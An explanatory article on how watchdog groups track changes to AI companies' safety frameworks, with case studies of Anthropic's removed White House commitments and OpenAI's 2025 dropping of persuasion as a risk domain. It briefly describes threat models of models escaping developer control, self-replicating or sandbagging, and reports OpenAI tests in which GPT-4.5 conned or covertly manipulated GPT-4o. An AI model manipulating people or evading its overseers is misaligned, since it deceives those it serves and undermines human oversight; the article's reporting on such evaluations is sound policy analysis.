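# How watchdog groups track risk domains and thresholds across revisions of AI safety frameworks

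## Safety frameworks, their risk domains, and the groups that compare versions

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe dangers it tests its models for and what it will do when a model becomes dangerous enough. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading companies write their own frameworks, post them on their websites and revise them when they see fit. A promise in one version can disappear from the next, so a few outsiders keep the old versions, compare them with the new ones and publish the differences.

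### How a framework works

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells a general-purpose chatbot and worries that someone might use it to make a biological weapon. Its safety framework then includes biological weapons as a risk domain, a kind of danger that the framework covers. For that domain, Larkfield sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it promises stronger protection. A model reaches this threshold if it could guide a biology graduate with no laboratory experience through the production of a known pathogen. To test a new model, Larkfield gives two groups of graduates the same planning task, lets one group use the model and the other only a search engine, and has virologists grade the plans. If the group with the model does much better, Larkfield concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. The framework then requires two safeguards before Larkfield may release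 the model. The company must add filters that block dangerous requests, and it must tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy and run.

A company can weaken any part of this chain. Larkfield could delete the biology chapter, which would show in the table of contents, but it could also make changes that wouldn't show there. It could rewrite the threshold to refer to people with no scientific training at all. Safeguards would then arrive later, because the model has to do much more of the work for these people before it crosses the threshold, even though the new wording sounds stricter because there are far more of them. Or the company could leave the threshold alone and test once a year instead of before every release, or change "will block" to "may block".

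Real frameworks vary a good deal around this pattern. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and all twelve included some account of how the company would update its framework.

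The most common risk domains are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research, where the worry is that a model could work at the level of an expert researcher and speed up the development of its successors. Many companies widen the weapons domain to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some also cover large-scale manipulation, models that copy themselves across servers and earn money to keep running, or models that behave well when observed while secretly pursuing other goals.

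In the version that METR surveyed, Anthropic's lower CBRN threshold was the ability to help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats also concerned novices, but the model had to give meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If a company moved such a baseline to the current year, a new model would have to improve on much better tools before it counted as dangerous. The threshold would rise even though its heading and nearly all of its wording stayed the same.

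METR has also drafted a sample framework for an imaginary developer, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is useful for seeing a complete framework without any particular company's history.

### What companies promised in Seoul

For the first eight months, companies published frameworks on their own initiative. Governments then asked for them, and on 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with European, Middle Eastern and Asian firms such as Mistral AI, G42 and Samsung. They promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for the risks they would accept. Computer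 Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that they also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The thresholds were due by the following summit, in France, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Four more companies signed later. That makes twenty signatories, against METR's count of twelve published frameworks at the end of 2025.

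The commitments were voluntary, so a company that signed them in Seoul, published a strict framework and weakened it a year later would break no law. It might have to explain the change, but only if someone noticed it.

### The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch

Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, founded The Midas Project in early 2024. In the launch post, he modeled its approach on the campaigns that pushed American food companies to give up eggs from caged hens. Those campaigns picked a company that lagged behind its industry and threatened its reputation until it caught up. Johnston's first target was Cognition, a start-up that makes an autonomous coding agent. He could find no published safety policy from the company, and it had not returned his emails.

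The Midas Project began with very little money. In a late-2024 appeal on Manifund, a funding site for charitable projects, Johnston described himself as its only full-time employee. With less than $25,000 and some volunteers, he had built a platform for monitoring changes to AI safety policies, among other things. Most of the income came from individual donors, and the largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks from AI. Johnston reported that some institutions found the work too adversarial to fund. He also acknowledged that the group had no strong record yet of changing what companies do. On its home page, the group describes itself as a tax-exempt nonprofit funded by public donations and says most of its campaigners are unpaid volunteers.

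The group maintains a public dashboard called Watchtower. According to Brittney Gallagher, writing in the group's own publication, Model Republic, Watchtower tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Her article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), cites Watchtower analyses of events from February 2026, so the group was still adding to the page that spring.

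The Midas Project campaigns as well as keeping records, which is useful context for its commentary. At the launch, Johnston sat on the board of PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful models. One reader of the launch post objected that the group's website named neither its staff nor its backers. Johnston answered that a nonprofit's annual filings would disclose this information, and that he wanted to protect contributors who might make powerful enemies. Anyone with both versions of a PDF can still check whether a sentence was removed.

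He was right to expect enemies, or at least friction. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed his group that year and, by his account, demanded its communications with journalists, among others. Another advocacy group, Encode, had received a nearly identical subpoena. OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas as part of preserving evidence in the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk, and said they aimed to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.

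AI Lab Watch is a smaller project, a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman launched and described in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He listed what he thought developers should do to avert catastrophe, then used public evidence to grade how closely they followed that list. He rebuilt the site in 2025, and in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025) he introduced a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which examined the tests that companies run for dangerous abilities. He had reservations about his grades, and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

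The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch from the investor Jaan Tallinn, with the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure as the receiving charity. The Midas Project is not on that list. Stein-Perlman said in a notice on the AI Lab Watch site that he no longer maintained it as of September 2025, so the scorecard is not a reliable guide to later framework revisions. He said he might return to it or hand it to someone else.

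The two projects also recorded different things, since a scorecard gives a company's position at one moment and Watchtower logs changes from one version to the next. Stein-Perlman tracked some changes in his posts too. When Google DeepMind revised its framework, he linked the announcement, the new text and the original, and complained that the result was "not very commitment-y". He quoted a passage in which the company wrote that it "intend[s]" to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, a verb choice of the kind careful readers typically look for.

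### How to compare two versions

Comparing two versions requires both texts, and the older one can be hard to find because a company can put a new file at the same web address and take the old one down. Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of public pages, which also help to date a change. If a sentence appears in Monday's copy but not in Thursday's, the company removed it in between. Since November 2025, Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* project has checked 56 policy documents from 12 AI services twice a day. The project tracks how providers regulate the use of their products, but the same technique would work for safety frameworks.

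Watchdog groups also use developers' change logs, which list what each developer altered in its framework. Anthropic keeps a log that explains its changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scored the frameworks, found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. It concluded that without logs and reasons, outside readers cannot easily tell which revisions are legitimate.

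Suppose Larkfield's first framework had chapters on biological weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control (the danger that a model escapes its operators' direction). The second version has chapters on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack and "advanced autonomy". To compare the versions, a reviewer matches up their chapters. Software that marks inserted and deleted words does this well when the company has edited lightly. If the company has reordered the chapters, the software will mark much of the document as new, and the reviewer has to match the chapters by subject. Biological weapons matches CBRN, and loss of control probably matches advanced autonomy, but manipulation has no counterpart in the second version.

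The next step is to list everything in the old text that has no counterpart in the new one, including numbers, footnotes and verbs. Additions belong on a separate list, partly for fairness and partly because an addition can explain a deletion. Larkfield's new CBRN chapter covers more kinds of weapon than its old biology chapter, so the framework has widened there, though it has apparently narrowed elsewhere.

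The heading may be missing because Larkfield dropped manipulation, which would leave no threshold, test or safeguard for it, or because the company renamed the domain. Companies often use different names for much the same risk. In METR's survey, OpenAI calls automated AI research "AI Self-improvement", Google DeepMind calls it "Machine Learning R&D" and Amazon calls it "Automated AI R&D", so a keyword search for one name would miss the other two.

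Merged domains are harder to judge. Microsoft treats AI research as part of a wider domain called "Advanced Autonomy", while Magic, a company building coding models, gives AI research and self-replication separate headings. Both arrangements are reasonable, but when a company merges separate headings, a domain can remain as a list item and lose the threshold that used to trigger safeguards. Groups comparing versions therefore have to check for the threshold as well as the domain's name.

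Finally, Larkfield may have moved manipulation to another document, perhaps its usage policy for customers or a compliance framework, which a developer writes to meet a legal duty to publish a safety framework. A move can matter as much as a deletion if the new document carries weaker obligations, or none. It can also strengthen a promise if a regulator enforces the new document.

After that, the comparer checks each deletion against the change log and the company's announcement, then asks the company about it. The answer may correct a misreading, and it gives the comparer a stated position to check against later events. Gallagher gives an example from February 2026 that concerned compliance with a framework rather than a change to its text. Google had released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's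 framework commits it to new evaluations when an update materially increases performance, and the Midas Project asked whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. In response to a follow-up question, the company added that it had conducted further safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate document, and Gallagher took this to suggest that Deep Think had been running on the new model, contrary to Google's first answer.

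The last step is to publish a report. A useful report quotes the old and new wording, links to both files, and includes the company's reply, so that readers can judge the difference themselves and a journalist can check the story in an hour.

A framework shows only what a company has promised to do. Larkfield might still test for manipulation after deleting the chapter, or might never have tested for it. To find out, a reader has to turn to the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its test results and safeguards.

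### Announced, logged and unlisted changes

Developers vary widely in how openly they disclose revisions, so each change is labelled announced, logged or unlisted. A change is announced if the developer publicised it, as Larkfield did when it said in a blog post that its framework no longer covers manipulation. A change is logged if it appears only in the developer's change log. For example, the developer might praise the framework as clearer in a blog post but list the deletion only at the back of the PDF. A change is unlisted if the developer didn't mention it anywhere.

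These labels describe whether a company disclosed a change, not how important the change is. A company can announce the removal of a framework's central promise and leave a corrected typing error unlisted. An unlisted change also does not prove concealment, because a company that rewrites a whole document may summarise the changes in haste and omit many of them.

"Unlisted" is also the hardest label to justify, since using it means claiming that something does not exist. Whoever compares the versions needs to have checked the announcement, the change log, any appendix, and preferably what the company's staff posted on the day of release. It also helps to archive the change log, because a developer can add a missing entry after a complaint, and later readers will see a complete list and not understand the complaint.

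### What California's SB 53 requires

California has required some of this disclosure since January 2026 under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which it enacted on 29 September 2025. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

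Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased model weights, and the criteria that trigger an update. The company chooses the content, but once it has published the framework, failing to follow it violates state law.

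The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. On a plain reading, a new text can be in force for most of a month before outsiders see it. The Act does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so the developer is the first to judge whether a deletion counts.

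The Act's definition of catastrophic risk makes that judgement harder. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with CBRN weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. This list omits manipulation of public opinion and automated AI research, so a company like Larkfield could delete its manipulation chapter and argue that the change was not material under the Act.

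Developers may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Anyone comparing versions can see that a passage was blacked out but can't read it.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect them. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. A watchdog group that finds a violation can publish its findings or take them to the Attorney General. The Act also protects employees who assess or manage these risks from retaliation if they report a violation to the Attorney General or to certain people inside the company.

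The Act lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new text, gives a reason, and then follows the new text. Gallagher counts this among the law's main failings, along with thin minimum standards and the lack of any independent check on compliance, and she contrasts the $1 million ceiling with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. She also reports the opposing view of the policy writer Dean Ball, that leaving the content of frameworks open is arguably a strength of the law because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set the right standards. Ball's point is a good one about technical thresholds, but it is weaker against a duty to explain revisions, which requires no technical foresight. Before 2026, the companies the Act covers could leave a deletion unlisted at little legal risk, but now they need to be confident that the Attorney General would not call it material.

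## Anthropic removes its White House commitments from a web page (March 2025)

In early March 2025, The Midas Project reported that Anthropic had deleted from its website some commitments it made to the Biden administration in 2023, including promises to share information about AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. The web page was not a safety framework and set no capability thresholds or conditions for releasing a model, but the press covered the deletion within days. An Anthropic co-founder replied publicly that the company still followed the commitments.

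### What Anthropic promised in 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. Under the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments took effect immediately and were based on the principles of safety, security and trust. Eight more companies signed that September.

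Some of the commitments resemble parts of a safety framework. The companies agreed to have staff and outsiders test AI systems before release, and to invest in cybersecurity. They also agreed to develop watermarks for AI-generated content, and to share information with governments and each other on subjects such as dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to research bias and discrimination, and this promise later made headlines.

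That last promise is looser than anything in a typical framework. A company that promises research on bias hasn't said how much it will do, by when, or what will happen if the results are bad. Such a promise would be hard to break, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has stopped keeping it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) explains that the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Congress had passed no such law by March 2025, so by their own terms the commitments still applied, regardless of who was president.

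### The page and its relaunch

Anthropic began listing its promises in one place in November 2024. Swift (2024) counted 72 of them in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, all made over the previous sixteen months, going back to the White House announcement. The company's policy chief described the aim as "Walk the walk when you talk the talk." Anthropic asked other developers for feedback, and an executive described the list as a possible start on an industry standard.

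In two archived copies, most of the page describes what Anthropic does, under headings such as risk assessment and information sharing. A line below most of these descriptions names the related pledges. The page ends with a list of eight pledges, each from a different agreement. The 2023 White House commitments are fourth, two places below the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks, and a separate White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse is seventh.

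In February 2025 Anthropic included the material again in a larger "Transparency Hub", which also covered model testing, abuse detection on its platform, and internal governance. Plushcap (2025), a site that summarises technology companies' blog posts, dates the announcement to 28 February. One purpose of the hub was to meet documentation requirements from many voluntary commitments in a single place.

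### How the deletion became news

The Midas Project found that the 2023 commitments were missing from the renamed page and described the gap in a series of posts on X. TechCrunch reported the story. People of Color in Tech covered it in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) on 6 March, six days after the date Plushcap gives for the hub's announcement.

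According to People of Color in Tech, the deleted text included the promises on sharing risk information and on bias research, while the promises on image-based sexual abuse remained. This is probably because the image-abuse promises belonged to a separate entry, so Anthropic could remove the whole 2023 entry and leave them in place.

Some weeks before Anthropic removed the commitments, President Trump had revoked a Biden executive order on AI and then signed one of his own that called for AI "free from ideological bias". People of Color in Tech pointed out that the new order did not mention discrimination by AI systems, and that several technology companies had removed language about diversity from their websites. Given this timing and context, readers could easily take the deletion for another concession to the new administration.

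Anthropic kept the image-abuse pledge, which counts somewhat against that explanation because this pledge also came from Biden's White House. But research on discrimination was much more politically exposed than work against sexual abuse, so the fact that Anthropic kept one pledge doesn't settle why it removed the other. There is no direct evidence of a political motive.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied in The Midas Project's thread. He wrote that "This isn't a change in substance", acknowledged that the change had caused some confusion, and said the company was "working on a fix" and continued to follow the White House commitments. People of Color in Tech paraphrased him as saying that the removal was not intentional, which goes further than the words it quoted. His reply is also consistent with an editor cutting the entry on purpose, perhaps because other pledges on the page covered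 similar ground, and not expecting anyone to read the cut as a change of policy.

The Midas Project had little record of changing what companies do, but a co-founder of Anthropic, a leading developer, quickly promised a correction in reply to its posts. The correction concerned one entry on a web page and required very little of Anthropic.

### Deleted, unannounced or abandoned?

A headline about a company quietly removing commitments can lead readers to believe that Anthropic deleted the text, gave no notice, and gave up the promises. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

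There is little doubt about the deletion. The Midas Project identified what was removed and what remained, and Clark did not dispute it. He also promised a fix, which implies that something on the page needed fixing.

Anthropic also probably gave no notice of the removal. The company publicised the new hub, but Plushcap's summary of the announcement doesn't mention removing anything. Clark didn't point to an earlier explanation either, which would have been the natural answer to a charge of secrecy. Anthropic may have lost the entry by accident while rebuilding the page.

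The word "quietly" is weak evidence that Anthropic was trying to hide the removal. Swift also wrote in November that Anthropic had "quietly published" the list, and nobody would take that to mean the company was hiding its promises.

Most of the evidence suggests that Anthropic did not abandon the commitments. Clark explicitly denied it, and the company later restored the entry. Removing the entry could not have cancelled the promises, since the official text is still public on the archived Biden White House website. The removal did deprive readers of Anthropic's own acknowledgement that it considered itself bound.

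Whether Anthropic was keeping the promises is harder to establish, and neither the deletion nor the denial is much evidence either way. In a copy of the page from August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described its membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety research, and its work with government testing institutes in Britain and the United States, which are relevant to sharing information. On discrimination, the company wrote that it conducts research on discriminatory model outputs and linked to a paper from December 2023. The paper is evidence that Anthropic did some of the promised work soon after making the promise, but not that the work was continuing in March 2025.

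### When the entry came back

The copy of the page that Anthropic dated 28 August lists the White House commitments again, so the company restored them at some point in the six months after Clark's reply.

The other archived copy is of limited help in narrowing this down because its date is unreliable. Anthropic (2024) marked it as last updated on 19 November 2024, but the text describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use AI in their work, which the company launched in February 2025. Someone must have edited the page after the marked date. This copy also includes the White House commitments, so it shows the page either shortly before the deletion or after the repair. The later date is somewhat more likely because the title already includes "Transparency Hub".

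This can mislead anyone who compares versions. A reader who trusted the printed date would place the copy more than three months before the deletion and might take it for the original text. A reader who had only the two archived copies would find the commitments in both and see no sign that they had been missing. Anthropic (2026) now links to archived versions of the page for each half-year since January 2025. These should help outsiders follow slow changes, but a deletion that lasts a few weeks can easily fall between two of them. The Midas Project could report this deletion because it looked at the page while the entry was gone.

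The repair was also fairly minimal. In the August copy, the 2023 commitments appear only in the list at the end. The lines that name related pledges cite the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and the image-abuse pledge, but not the 2023 commitments. The section on sharing risk information, for example, cites three other agreements and omits them. Readers can see that Anthropic still acknowledges the 2023 commitments, but they have to work out which of its practices are meant to fulfil them. The copy with the unreliable date has the same gap. If that copy predates the deletion, the page had never made the connection clear.

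### Why bias falls outside safety frameworks

The August copy also shows that Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research. Anthropic put discrimination on a separate list of "other domains" that it studies and assesses, along with child safety and election integrity. It did the same in July 2026, after revising the policy. The company may test a model for bias, but no result would trigger a safeguard under the framework.

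There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Suppose an employer uses Larkfield's chatbot to sort job applications, and the chatbot ranks people with foreign names lower. A weak model can do this as easily as a strong one, so it makes more sense to check every model an employer might use than to wait until a model reaches some level of ability. The harm is also spread over thousands of small decisions, whereas frameworks focus on dangers that could kill many people or do enormous damage.

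Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on the harm that present technology can do. Her comments appear in the AI Now Institute's *AI Company Anthropic Amends Core Safety Principle Amid Growing Competition in Sector*, which concerns a later revision of the policy. Her example is ordinary chatbot errors, but the argument extends fairly easily to bias.

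Even someone who rejects Khlaaf's criticism should want outsiders to be able to find the promises about bias. If capability thresholds are the wrong tool for addressing discrimination, a company's commitments on it will be in usage policies, voluntary pledges and pages like this one. Anthropic made other such pledges besides the 2023 one, since the August copy links its research on discriminatory outputs to the G7 code and to a business pledge made in Seoul. But a watchdog group that compared only safety frameworks would have missed the deletion.

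The subject probably also helped the story spread. People of Color in Tech has readers who care about discrimination and may never have read a safety framework. The publication probably would not have covered a reworded threshold for AI research, even though that would have been a more consequential change to Anthropic's safeguards. Press attention is therefore a poor measure of how much a revision matters.

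Even today, California's SB 53 would not require a company to explain a deletion like this one, because the law requires companies to justify changes only to their safety frameworks.

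## OpenAI drops persuasion from its Preparedness Framework (April 2025)

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. This version dropped persuasion, one of the original four risk domains, which covered a model's ability to change what people believe or get them to act. OpenAI announced this removal but not several others. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that its list of changes did not mention that it had ended a promise to test specially trained copies of its models. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

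### Where the old domains went

The first version (December 2023), which OpenAI (2023) labelled a beta, described four levels of risk in each domain: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead sorts dangers into two lists. "Tracked categories" have capability thresholds, and OpenAI promises to test for them before it releases a major new model. "Research categories" have no thresholds, but OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen and how to measure it.

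| Risk domain | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Research list |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |
| Automated AI research | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Tracked, as "AI Self-improvement" |
| Self-replication and long independent action | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Research list, under two headings |
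| "Unknown unknowns" | A continuous search for new dangers | No counterpart |
| Underperforming on purpose in tests ("sandbagging") | Absent | Research list |
| Undermining safeguards | Absent | Research list |

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list because it could not study them properly. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and a builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI's earlier *deep research system card* concluded that the agent, which browses the web and writes reports, could not meaningfully help anyone build such a weapon, but warned that the company had tested it only with unclassified information. The new label therefore roughly matched the testing OpenAI had been able to do. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz said he could live with this change because he considers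 biology by far the biggest of the four weapons threats.

Mowshowitz objected much more to what happened to autonomy. In 2023, a model could reach the critical level for autonomy by surviving and copying itself on the open internet while funding itself, by getting itself out past OpenAI's security, or by doing AI research entirely on its own. The 2025 version has a threshold for AI research and mentions models that break out of OpenAI's controls under cybersecurity, but it no longer has a threshold for self-replication. OpenAI plans to make self-replication a tracked category if the danger matures, which means it would have to write the threshold when it already had reason to worry. OpenAI said it was waiting because its account of how the harm would come about was not yet mature enough. Mowshowitz thought this clearly wrong and pointed to RepliBench, a new benchmark whose results that week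 suggested to him that models were close to replicating on their own.

OpenAI also raised the threshold for AI research. Its 2023 example of critical ability was a model that finds and confirms, without help, a way to train models with half the computing power. The 2025 text requires either a "superhuman" research scientist or a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that at least three generations of models would have passed before anyone could confirm the second condition.

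The revision also made some thresholds harder to reach and others easier. Under the 2023 framework, a model reached the high level for weapons if it helped people with basic training make a known weapon, or if it let an expert devise a new kind of threat. OpenAI kept the first criterion but now counts an expert's new threat only at the critical level, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. Two months earlier, the company was still testing for the older, broader version. Biosecurity experts worked through 31 scenarios for novel threats with OpenAI's deep research and found none that reached high. The critical threshold for cybersecurity became somewhat easier to reach. A model previously had to find serious flaws across all software projects, but now finding them in many well-defended critical systems is enough.

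Unlike the other domains, "unknown unknowns" was a promise OpenAI made in 2023 to keep looking for catastrophic dangers missing from its list, and it gave a team the job of arguing for additions. In the new version, OpenAI reviews the list periodically or when it learns something significant. Mowshowitz considers this a completely different policy, because it deals with a danger only after someone has identified it. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch was glad to see the old promise go, writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. If he is right, the deletion reduced protection only slightly in practice, although it also means that nobody can now ask OpenAI what the search has turned up.

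Persuasion is the only old domain on neither list, though parts of it remain elsewhere in the framework. The 2023 version included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) under persuasion. The 2025 version includes social engineering in its definition of long-range autonomy, as something a model might need to do during a cyberattack, and puts deception under undermining safeguards. It no longer covers the concern that a model could change the minds of very large numbers of people.

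### How OpenAI had scored its models on persuasion

OpenAI had been testing its models for persuasion, sometimes in detail. The *GPT-4o system card*, from August 2024, rated the model above low risk only in persuasion. OpenAI set its thresholds in advance, then had people read articles by GPT-4o, or talk to a GPT-4o chatbot, about political topics. It compared the effect on their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. Overall the AI material was no more persuasive, but it did better in three of twelve cases, which put GPT-4o just over the threshold for medium risk.

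The study of GPT-4o's voice was larger, with more than 3,800 participants from US states without competitive Senate races, a precaution in an election year. Recordings of the AI voice shifted opinions 78% as much as recordings of a human voice, and conversations with the model shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later, and OpenAI rated the voice low risk.

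Under the rules at the time, a model's overall score was its highest score in any domain, so GPT-4o's persuasion score alone made it a medium-risk model.

OpenAI also rated every later model it scored on persuasion in early 2025 as medium. The *o3-mini system card*, from January, rated that model medium for persuasion, CBRN and autonomy. To test deep research, the company used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Human graders, none of them the original posters, rated replies from the forum and from the model. The model's reply beat a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80 to 90% of the time. OpenAI pointed out that no model had gone past 95%, and that deep research was too slow and expensive to be well suited to mass propaganda.

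GPT-4.5 followed at the end of February, seven weeks before the new framework. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* describes two games in which the model tried to manipulate GPT-4o. In one, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of the games, often by asking for only two or three dollars, compared with 36% for deep research. In the other, GPT-4.5 had to get GPT-4o to use a secret codeword without making it suspicious. It succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 24% for deep research. These were the best results OpenAI had seen on either game, but they show one model fooling another, which is weak evidence about whether GPT-4.5 could manipulate voters.

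No earlier model had scored high on persuasion, and OpenAI could deploy any model that scored medium or lower, so the domain had not blocked a release. OpenAI therefore had no obvious need to delete it to get a particular model past its own rules. The timing still attracted suspicion, because OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the day after it published the framework. In the system card for those models, OpenAI (2025) reported that neither reached the high threshold in any of the three tracked categories. The card gave no persuasion rating, so outsiders cannot tell from its risk ratings whether o3 would have been the first model to score high.

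In both February system cards, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real-world influence also depends on how a message is personalised and spread, and on how often people see it. Some of the influence operations it had caught relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. This is a good criticism of the con-artist game. Readers of those cards would have expected better tests of persuasion, but OpenAI removed the domain from the framework instead.

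### Does persuasion fail OpenAI's criteria?

OpenAI's explanation was that the framework covers only severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To become a tracked category, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

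- Plausible: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the size in the definition.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

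OpenAI did not say which of these persuasion fails, so the argument has to be reconstructed.

Persuasion fairly clearly meets the novelty criterion. OpenAI's main worry in 2023 was that models would make persuasive material almost free to produce, and an outcome counts as new if it used to cost far more. OpenAI would also find it hard to deny that the harm is plausible, because its 2023 framework said that a model at the high level could dramatically affect elections and that one at the critical level would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

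Persuasion has more difficulty meeting the severity criterion, partly because the definition counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses. A manipulated election does not kill anyone directly. A propaganda campaign could set off a war or a massacre, but only if many other people also made terrible decisions. If OpenAI counted the loss of a working democracy as a severe harm, persuasion would easily meet the criterion. The company is entitled to leave that harm out of a document about mass casualties, but this is a choice about what to protect, and OpenAI offered no argument for it.

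OpenAI's best argument is probably that severe harm from persuasion is hard to measure. The GPT-4o study shows that persuasion itself can be measured on real people with a fair comparison. But under the criterion, tests must also track severe harm, and persuading a chatbot to give up three dollars is far from swaying a country. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, Fortune), an anonymous AI safety researcher defended the removal on similar grounds. He called persuasion more amorphous than weapons or hacking and hard to evaluate before release, and thought it reasonable for OpenAI to handle it through its terms of service.

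Mowshowitz thought only the last criterion, on harms that are immediate or beyond repair, could technically exclude persuasion. He accepted that a company has less need to prevent a harm in advance if society can notice and fix it, but he objected that persuasion can take away people's wish to fix it. People whom a model has convinced will not want to undo the result, and they may argue against anyone who does. A model at the old critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and it could presumably also convince its testers that it had no such ability. Mowshowitz expected such problems to start well below that level.

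The evidence from 2024 and early 2025 fell far short of that. GPT-4o's voice had almost no effect after a week, and the best models argued about as well as a strong contributor to a Reddit forum. But that gap is a poor reason to drop the domain, because thresholds are meant to describe abilities that models do not have yet. For example, OpenAI kept a threshold for a superhuman research scientist, although it did not have one in 2025 either.

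OpenAI also held AI self-improvement to a looser standard than persuasion. It tracks self-improvement because a sudden acceleration in AI could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. That harm is indirect, and OpenAI does not say exactly how people would die or lose money. The same kind of argument would justify tracking persuasion.

Even if persuasion fails the criteria, OpenAI hasn't explained why it is missing from the research list, which is for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Nuclear weapons are on that list even though OpenAI has no complete way of testing for them. To leave persuasion off as well, the company would need to believe that persuasion couldn't even contribute to severe harm, which is very hard to reconcile with what it wrote in 2023.

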